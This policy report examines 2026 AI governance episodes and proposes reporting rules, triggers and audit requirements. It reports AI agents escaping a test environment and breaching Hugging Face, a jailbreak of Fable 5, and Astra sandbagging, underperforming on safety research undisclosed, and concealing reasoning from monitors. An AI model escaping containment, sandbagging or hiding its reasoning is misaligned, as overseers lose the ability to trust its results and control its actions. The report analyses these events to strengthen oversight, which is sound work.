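In Anthropic's internal tests, Claude Mythos Preview found software flaws by itself, faster and on a larger scale than people or existing tools could. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* reports that the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Because attackers with access to the model could have exploited such flaws, Anthropic shared it only with selected organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic called this arrangement Project Glasswing.

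On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. They could act quickly partly because Anthropic had already briefed senior officials privately. But the meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement, so the bankers learned of a serious threat but not what they were obliged to do about it. WHO's declaration in January 2020 had a similar weakness, although WHO at least gave every government written advice.

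The Yale Journal on Regulation article proposes that regulators decide in advance what would justify such a meeting and who must attend, and afterward send each institution a written summary for its board. Written records can come out in lawsuits and limit regulators' later decisions, but without a summary, each bank's lawyers have to work out for themselves what the warning required.

| Date | Event | Days since the announcement |
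|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, and officials warn the banks | 0 |
| 4 May | News breaks of a plan for compulsory Pentagon tests | 27 |
| 5 May | The Commerce Department announces testing agreements with three companies | 28 |
| Late May | The White House postpones an executive order on AI | About 50 |
| 2 June | President Trump signs a nearly identical order | 56 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public | 63 |
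| 1 August | Agencies' deadline for a voluntary testing framework | 116 |

The Trump administration had opposed AI regulation, but in May it sent conflicting signals about whether it would review models before their release. *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (Axios, 2026) reported that officials were considering requiring the Pentagon to test any model used by federal, state or local governments. The next day, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) called this a sharp change of approach. Later that month, the White House invited AI executives to the signing of an executive order, then abruptly canceled the signing (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026).

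Officials also tried to influence who could use Mythos. About 50 organizations had the model by early May, when the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add another 70. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the White House cited national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its users and the government. The expansion would have let more organizations repair their software, but it would also have created more chances for thieves to steal access or careless employees to leak it. The company and the White House had no agreed rule for weighing these risks, so they had to negotiate.

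### The June executive order

Trump's 2 June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, with a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency would designate a model a "covered frontier model". By the same deadline, agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) points out that this would let officials see a model earlier than if the 30 days counted back from its public release.

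The order ruled out using these provisions to create compulsory licensing, so companies were free to ignore the review process. Just Security, a legal publication, argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing by order unless a law passed by Congress authorized it.

The order also required the Department of Homeland Security, by 2 July, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for defence. That deadline fell 86 days after Bessent and Powell warned the heads of the big banks, although small banks depend on much of the same software.

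The government's framework was due 116 days after the Mythos announcement, slightly longer than METR's time horizon has recently taken to double. Anthropic's staged release gave selected organizations 63 days to repair their software before the company sold a comparably powerful model, with safeguards against hacking, to the public. The framework was not due for another 53 days.

On 3 August a White House official said the agencies had finished on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Officials discussed it with invited companies the next day, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that they did not intend to publish it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according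 to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

The deadline apparently pushed agencies to finish, but outsiders can't check whether the framework contains what the order required. There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret, since a developer could train a model to score just below a known threshold. Those reasons apply much less to the rules for choosing which partners get early access. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and that smaller developers worry a system shaped by a few dominant companies will favour those companies. Stock exchanges, by contrast, publish how far prices must fall before trading halts, which can encourage selling beforehand but also lets every firm prepare.

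### The Fable 5 shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that blocked most requests related to hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Within days, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way of phrasing requests that got around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak).

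Most of the times below, all Eastern, come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, night | Amazon tells officials about the jailbreak |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 |
| Friday, 1:00 pm | According to a source at Anthropic, officials give it 90 minutes to take both models down |
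| Friday, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives an export-control order |
| Friday, about 10:00 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets selected American organizations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | It withdraws the order |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

Officials went from warning to shutdown in about a day. The order itself took effect in under five hours, but lasted 18 days.

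The order required Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so the company shut the models off for everyone, including Americans. A similar lack of practical preparation had kept SVB from borrowing against its bonds in time.

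### The legal power behind the order

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as a confidential written notice telling a particular company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The department can act quickly this way because it doesn't have to write a general regulation first. It often sends such letters to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this order unprecedented, because it covered foreign nationals everywhere.

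The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that an export-control expert told Reuters the department had never used this power before. The second was a regulation on items that could reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would make possible.

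It is also doubtful that using an AI model counts as an export. Under American regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. But Fable 5's users receive only its answers, not its weights (the numbers that make it work). The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service that these rules don't cover.

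Officials could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on many of that model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself has repeatedly warned about this. Harvard Law Review finds the reply weak, because the regulations exclude compiled software from this kind of export, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

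Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. On 18 June, Rep. Liccardo's office had asked the Commerce Department whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 law (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

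Officials also used an old power to guarantee SVB's deposits over a single weekend, but Congress had designed that power for failing banks and had specified who must approve its use and on what grounds. Officials improvised the Fable 5 order from a tool built for other purposes. The letter gave no details of the threat, and the order had no expiry date. Anthropic had to negotiate the terms of its return in private, whereas stock exchanges publish their rules for restarting trading.

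### Whether the order was justified

The evidence behind the order came mainly from Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much less capable Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and also thought the government had overreacted. More than a hundred technology and cybersecurity executives asked officials to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, although many had an interest in getting the models back.

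The government's case depended more on what might follow from a broken safeguard than on the particular flaws that Amazon's researchers found. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public because of what it could do. The company also conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that very broadly bypasses a model's safeguards. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Officials may also have had in mind that their review framework was seven weeks away.

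Anthropic replied that its staff and outside testers had spent thousands of hours looking for such a jailbreak before the launch and had not found one. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that officials had not objected. Another source told Reuters that officials had approved the release.

The rule for acting under uncertainty favours waiting when a little more evidence would settle much of the question. That was largely true here, because staff could quickly run Amazon's tasks on older models and compare the results. A brief pause for this test would have been easier to defend. Keeping a product used by hundreds of millions of people offline for 18 days required stronger evidence than Amazon's report seems to have contained, especially since security teams also lost access.

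To address the problem, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also rejects more harmless programming requests. On 26 June the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 companies and institutions (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). Four days later it withdrew all the controls, after Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, cooperate on future models and report malicious activity. DW reports that the department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises.

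Some observers suspected that officials were punishing Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk. An administration official told Axios that officials did not treat other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos.

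OpenAI's experience fits that explanation. On 26 June it launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. By 8 July officials had approved a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Anthropic was therefore not the only company officials restricted, although the later request to OpenAI doesn't explain why they chose such a harsh measure on 12 June. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but fears that a president could use the same informal power against political enemies.

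The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) likewise concludes that companies now need the government's approval in practice. This makes future responses faster, because a company that has seen a competitor lose its product is likely to agree to a government request. It could also make officials less informed. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns that companies may stop reporting what their models can do if a report could lead to a ban.

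### OpenAI's alerts before and after the Hugging Face breach

While officials were deciding whether the public could use GPT-5.6, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills internally. In July, its agents escaped from one of these tests and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later said that GPT-5.6 Sol was involved but an unreleased prototype had carried out most of the break-in.

| Date | Event | Days since the 27 June alert |
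|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags the agents' activity, and OpenAI lets the test continue | 0 |
| 4 July | An internal service fails, and OpenAI takes it offline | 7 |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes testing | 10 |
| 8 July | The main attack begins | 11 |
| 11–13 July | The attack reaches its peak | 14–16 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing who is responsible | 19 |
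| 17 July | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | 20 |
| 19 July | An internal tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity | 22 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents are responsible | 23 |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly | 24 |

The dates up to 7 July come from CyberScoop, and most of the later ones from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several other warnings.

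The alert came 11 days before the main attack, which was early enough for OpenAI to act, and stopping the test would have been much easier than recalling a product. Even if staff thought there was only a 5% chance that the alert was serious, stopping would have been right if letting the agents continue could do more than 19 times as much harm as an unnecessary pause. When OpenAI did interrupt testing on 4 July, it resumed three days later, so a false alarm would probably have delayed work by only a few days. The delay was in deciding to stop the test. If a trigger stopped tests automatically, staff would not have to interrupt colleagues' work on weak evidence.

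The interruption on 4 July gave OpenAI another chance to reconsider. The company repaired the failed service and told its supplier about a security flaw, but the repair did not remove the danger from the agents themselves, and the main attack began the day after testing resumed.

OpenAI's second round of detection came too late to limit the main attack. The alert on 19 July came 11 days after that attack began and six days after its peak ended. Willison reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI staff did not realize their findings and the breach Hugging Face had announced were the same incident until 20 July, when they contacted Hugging Face about access credentials they had found. Hugging Face had already revoked those credentials.

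Hugging Face had detected and contained the attack by 16 July, when it published its notice and said it had reported the matter to law enforcement, according to *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* (The Record). It had tried to respond using Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work. It then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face had to improvise partly because of the kind of safeguards that American officials had just pressed Anthropic to strengthen.

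OpenAI told the public within a day of learning that its agents were responsible, but it took longer to release details. On 28 July it said that the models had also broken into accounts on other services and that it would notify the owners. It also said that it had deactivated the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. It published its technical report on 26 August, 60 days after the first alert.

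The government's review of GPT-5.6 did not address this danger. Officials approved the broad release by 8 July, the day the main attack began. The June order's framework might not have helped either, because its 30-day window comes before a planned release and OpenAI had built the prototype only for internal use. LawAI, a legal research institute, has since called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into how companies use AI internally.

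## What to measure and which results should trigger action

OpenAI received an alert about its agents 11 days before they attacked Hugging Face, but no rule required anyone to stop the test. Responding to a rapid AI takeoff in time would require measurements that change early and advance agreement on which results trigger which actions. Companies hold nearly all the relevant data, and most of it describes automation that has already happened.

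### Signs that AI research is speeding up

Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report a standard set of indicators. To detect the onset of an intelligence explosion, they suggest tracking the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and the pace of progress, for example in algorithmic efficiency, which improves when developers need less computing power to reach the same performance. They also ask for figures on how companies divide their research spending and reports of incidents involving internal AI systems.

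Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe 14 such metrics and the weaknesses of each. The table draws on their work. Nobody has measured the delays, so the delays in the table are rough estimates based on how a company would collect each figure.

| Indicator | Who holds the data | How late it arrives | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research done by AI | The company | Weeks to months | Companies can define a "contribution" differently |
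| Algorithmic efficiency | The company, though outsiders can estimate it from released models | Months to a year | Larger training runs can look like better algorithms |
| Division of research spending | The company's accountants | About a quarter | Dearer chips raise the share spent on computing |
| Oversight incidents | The company's monitoring staff | Days, or never if nobody notices | The count falls if AI systems get better at hiding |

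The share of work done by AI can be a misleading measure of how much AI speeds up research. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, AI wrote only a few percent of the code that Anthropic approved in January 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026, but code is only part of research. If researchers spend half their time on coding and half on work that AI can't speed up, even instant coding would only double their pace. Thomas Kwa of METR analyzed Anthropic's figures, and one comment on his analysis describes a team that can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

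The share can also understate how much research could soon speed up. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that AI could do nearly everything while one human task, such as setting the direction of research, still holds progress back. Automating that task might barely change the share but speed up research dramatically.

Outsiders who rely on released models learn about an acceleration very late. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Its data include a model released in November 2025, so the analysis appeared at least 19 months after the change. Some delay is unavoidable, because analysts need several models from before and after a change to distinguish it from noise. A company that tests its own unreleased models every week could detect the change much sooner.

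Anthropic's experience favours measuring what a model can do rather than the computing power used to train it, although computing power can be known earlier because companies plan training runs months ahead. In his December 2026 post on measuring capabilities for pacing, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates had usually been too high. A rule that applied only above 10^26 operations would have missed those models.

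Spending figures are more useful when companies also report how they use their computing power. If a company's annual spending on computing rises from $3 billion to $9 billion while its spending on research staff stays at $1 billion, the computing share rises from 75% to 90%. This could mean either that the company is running more AI researchers or that it did one very large training run. Analysts could tell which if the company reported how much computing power goes to running AI researchers and how much to experiments. The same breakdown would improve estimates of r, the number that determines whether progress accelerates after full automation. Companies will resist publishing it because it reveals their strategy to competitors, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments.

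A count of incidents means little unless we know how many the monitors miss. We can estimate this by instructing an AI system to sabotage experiments in a realistic test environment and recording how often the monitors catch it. If they catch half of the planted attempts and find ten real ones, the true number is probably nearer twenty, provided real attempts are no harder to spot. METR has tested internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI with simulated attackers of this kind. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that such tests examine automated monitors and don't show whether the people in charge still understand the research. It also points out that none of these metrics has a defined value at which automation becomes excessive.

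### What companies must report

Existing laws mostly require reports after something has gone wrong. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares the main ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and the AI Incident Reporting Act is only a proposal.

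The table shows how much a quantity grows before each deadline at two different doubling times. The first is the recent doubling time of METR's time horizon. The second is two weeks, the doubling time that software quality reaches late in the explosion modelled by Chan, Winter and colleagues. The table also includes a quarterly report for comparison.

| Time allowed | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes two weeks |
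|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (California) | 0.6% | 5% |
| 2 days (EU, infrastructure) | 1.3% | 10% |
| 72 hours (New York) | 1.9% | 16% |
| 5 days (EU, cybersecurity) | 3% | 28% |
| 3 months (a quarterly report) | 78% | about 90-fold |

The legal deadlines are short enough even for the faster pace. A quarterly report is barely adequate now and would be useless late in an intelligence explosion.

Cyberattacks develop faster than capabilities. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between three and five days after it began, so a report on the fifth day would have arrived as the peak was ending. The actual report would have come even later, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't recognized, and OpenAI took 12 days from the start of the main attack to discover that its own agents were responsible. Thailand's deadlines for reporting outbreaks had the same weakness. A 72-hour deadline starting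 from the first alert on 27 June would have expired eight days before the main attack.

None of these deadlines applies if a company automates its research and doubles its pace without an incident. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But Chan, Winter and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either cover internal AI research poorly or don't specify which indicators to report. California's 24-hour rule probably wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face breach either, since nobody was in imminent physical danger. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

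### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator who works inside a company can see signs of acceleration that no law requires the company to report. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite two American precedents for this arrangement, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

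Earlier reviews show why access matters. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, so it could judge both the argument and what Anthropic had removed for the public version. Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research was harder to check because it relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen only some of this evidence, through other projects. It concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case, partly because the argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before full automation.

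These arrangements are voluntary, and the evaluators can't order anyone to stop. They also depend on the companies they assess, which provide METR with access to models and the computing credits to run them. A company under pressure could narrow the scope of the next agreement. A permitted delay in publication also matters more as progress speeds up. At the current pace, a finding held back for three months describes models with little more than half the time horizon of the newest ones.

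### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

If-then commitments are supposed to settle the response before the evidence arrives. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, while a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. In hacking, a model is Critical if it can do either of these things:

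- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal

OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, its unreleased model Astra tested these commitments.

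| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and paused Astra work that fell short of stricter controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold, and said it would revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
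| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| Late September | Withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra |

OpenAI acted quickly at first, publishing *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the day after staff reached their conclusion, without waiting for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models over hacking risks.

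But OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra, only the work where the new controls were not in place. Its strongest measure, a two-week training pause, followed the Hugging Face breach, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had not made the expected update to the framework either, and was still planning the revision 11 days after it flagged Astra.

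OpenAI argues that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, models faced very hard hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

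OpenAI could also argue that it literally kept its promise, because the halt was to last only until it had specified suitable controls, and it announced stricter controls on the same day as the finding. The promise is weak in this respect because the company wrote the standard, decided when it had met it and ended its own pause. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, makes recommendations that senior management can reject.

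Critics have focused on what OpenAI failed to disclose or monitor. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised for Astra, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so breaking such a promise may also be illegal. In February a watchdog had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and the company told Fortune (2026) it was confident it had complied. The legal position is complicated because OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for its legal duties in May, and says some practices in the *Preparedness Framework* go beyond what the law requires.

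The commitment slowed OpenAI down, but only 27 days passed between the first announcement and the release. Commitments like this are also easy to withdraw. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but dropped the promise in February 2026. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, as long as it says so publicly and stays more protective than the competitor.

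The framework's threshold for AI self-improvement could trigger a halt much too late. One way to reach Critical is for AI to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have made as much progress as in 15 months at the 2024 pace before the halt applied. The other test, a research agent better than any human scientist, could be met earlier, but OpenAI gives no number for it.

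### Automatic, presumptive and advisory triggers

An automatic trigger starts the response without anyone having to decide. A presumptive trigger starts it unless somebody shows in time that the alarm is false. An advisory trigger only alerts people that they need to decide. OpenAI now uses all three.

Monitors automatically stop a task when they detect possibly unauthorized behaviour by the public version of Astra, although ChatGPT may let the user review the action and continue. Inside the company, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting something worrying. If a critical security boundary seems to have been crossed, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The Safety Advisory Group's findings are advisory, and the alert of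 27 June was in effect advisory too.

Under the presumptive rule, staff would have had to pause the June test within about an hour unless they could prove that nothing was wrong. But the rule works only where there is monitoring. OpenAI's earlier system did not cover every run that used tools, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that that system never covered the model that escaped, so the June alert presumably came from another tool. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of monitored work.

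Automatic triggers suit stops that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as trading halts in stock markets. Pausing one agent's task meets both conditions. Pausing a training run that occupies a data centre costs far more, so it makes sense to allow a short time for rebuttal first. Advisory triggers work best when the evidence is weak and the right response is to look more closely. They are a poor choice for fast incidents, because whoever receives the alert has to justify interrupting colleagues.

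### A tiered trigger with numbers

The following example uses invented thresholds and the accelerating case from Chan, Winter and colleagues' model, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. An official times each completed doubling and compares it with the first. Month 0 is the start of full automation.

| Level | Measured pace | Response | Month reached | Month known if data are 1 month late | Month known if data are 3 months late |
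|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 1.5 times the starting pace | Weekly reports, and evaluators check the raw data | 10.5 | 11.5 | 13.5 |
| Limit | 2.5 times | No extra computing power for AI researchers unless the company shows within seven days that the measurement is wrong | 14 | 15 | 17 |
| Pause | 5 times | The largest training runs stop until evaluators confirm a published list of safeguards | 16 | 17 | 19 |

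If the data are three months late, the limit on computing power starts only in month 17, when research is already about ten times as fast as at the start, and the pause comes two months later. Cutting the delay to one month brings both forward by two months. A lower threshold would also help, particularly for the watch level, where a false alarm leads to little more than extra reporting.

A pace indicator would miss a sudden breach, so a confirmed escape from a test environment should lead straight to the limit level. A framework published in 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, has a similar structure. According to Zhang and colleagues, crossing its "yellow lines" calls for more protection and oversight, while crossing its "red lines" can lead to restrictions on development or release.

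With two indicators, an institution can require stronger evidence for a pause than for closer monitoring. Suppose each indicator catches a real acceleration 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time, independently of the other. Acting when either one fires catches 96% of real accelerations, with a 19% chance of a false alarm, which is acceptable for closer monitoring. Requiring both catches only 64% but cuts the chance of a false alarm to 1%, which suits a disruptive pause. But if the same company calculates both indicators, they aren't independent, and one misleading definition could distort both.

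### How the measurements could fail

Companies that fear intervention have a reason to understate automation. For example, a company could count a result as human work whenever a person approved it, even if the approval took seconds. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that outside organizations collect some of the data themselves, using the same method at every company. A company may also exaggerate automation to impress investors, so auditors need to check for both understatement and exaggeration.

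AI systems can also distort a test by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag undetected when researchers pushed it to evade the monitors. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. This weakens the reassuring results from the cheating test, because a model that is better at concealment would also look better behaved.

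In November OpenAI reported that Astra had underperformed in real work and had not disclosed it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research. Most of OpenAI's monitors missed the difference. If a model can hold back on safety research, a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is weak evidence that the model lacks them. The two remedies in OpenAI's framework are to find a way of testing that overcomes sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's true ability.

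Tests also become too easy. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws, so that test can't measure how far its ability extends beyond that level. OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, partly because Astra might have seen the older ones in training. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, has warned that capability tests are not on track to fill the role that if-then commitments give them.

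Even good tests leave room for argument about a threshold. The words "many" and "hardened" in OpenAI's definition have no exact meaning, and the company took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding. It was right to impose controls at the start of that period. Its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to assess because outsiders can't see the standard it applied. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization. OpenAI could change that bar before the next release.

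False alarms are a practical problem even when each one does little harm. If monitors check 100,000 agent runs a day and wrongly flag one in 10,000, staff receive ten false alarms a day. If a real breach happens every 100 days, only about one alarm in a thousand is real. Pausing every time is still worthwhile if a breach does more than a thousand times as much harm as a short pause, which is plausible for an attack on another company. But people who have dismissed hundreds of false alarms will probably dismiss the real one too, much as Knight Capital's staff ignored 97 emails. OpenAI has warned that Astra's safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, so customers will press OpenAI to make them less sensitive.

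### Requirements that an auditor could check

An auditor could check each of the following from documents, logs or a drill. The numbers are judgements suited to the pace of late 2026. This section does not address who should have the power to enforce them.

1. Companies report the same indicators, including those for internal systems, at least every four weeks. If progress speeds up, the interval shrinks to a quarter of the current doubling time, so that capability grows by no more than about 19% between reports.
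2. The clock for reporting an incident starts at the first alert that staff can't explain. The company reports any alert still unexplained after 72 hours.
3. Somebody outside the company recalculates at least two indicators from raw data.
4. Every trigger has a written measurement, threshold, response, time limit for rebuttal and condition for restarting. Two auditors with the same data should agree on whether it has fired.
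5. If a company can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it treats the threshold as crossed.
6. In unannounced drills, staff pause a major AI workload within an hour of an alert.
7. The company plants sabotage attempts in its own research systems every month. It reports the share its monitors caught and the number of false alarms.
8. Outside evaluators publish their conclusions within 30 days and list the subject of each redaction.
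9. Someone who does not answer to the company's management confirms that it has met the conditions for restarting.

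## Powers to stop or slow AI work and limits on their abuse

An evaluator who finds that an AI company has crossed a safety threshold can report it but can't order the company to stop. Some governments can, but they wrote most of the relevant laws for other purposes, such as trade or disaster relief, and few of these laws clearly apply to a system that a company uses only for its own research.

### What governments can do now

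| Power | Who decides | Speed | Evidence needed | Reach over purely internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce Department | Hours | Officials' judgement that an export threatens national security | Only where foreign employees have access |
| US emergency economic powers | President | About a day | An unusual and extraordinary threat, largely from abroad | Only where foreigners have an interest |
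| US Defense Production Act | President, or agencies acting for the President | Days to weeks | A link to national defense | Possible but untested |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, through its AI Office | Weeks or months | A breach of the rules, or a serious and substantiated concern | Doubtful before a model goes on the market |
| China's Emergency Response Law | Local or national government | Hours to days | An emergency that has happened or is about to | Yes, in principle |

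The speeds are estimates, except for the first, which the Fable 5 order demonstrated in June 2026. A similar letter would bar a company's foreign employees from using the model, but it would do little to slow automated research because the company's American employees and the AI systems themselves would carry on.

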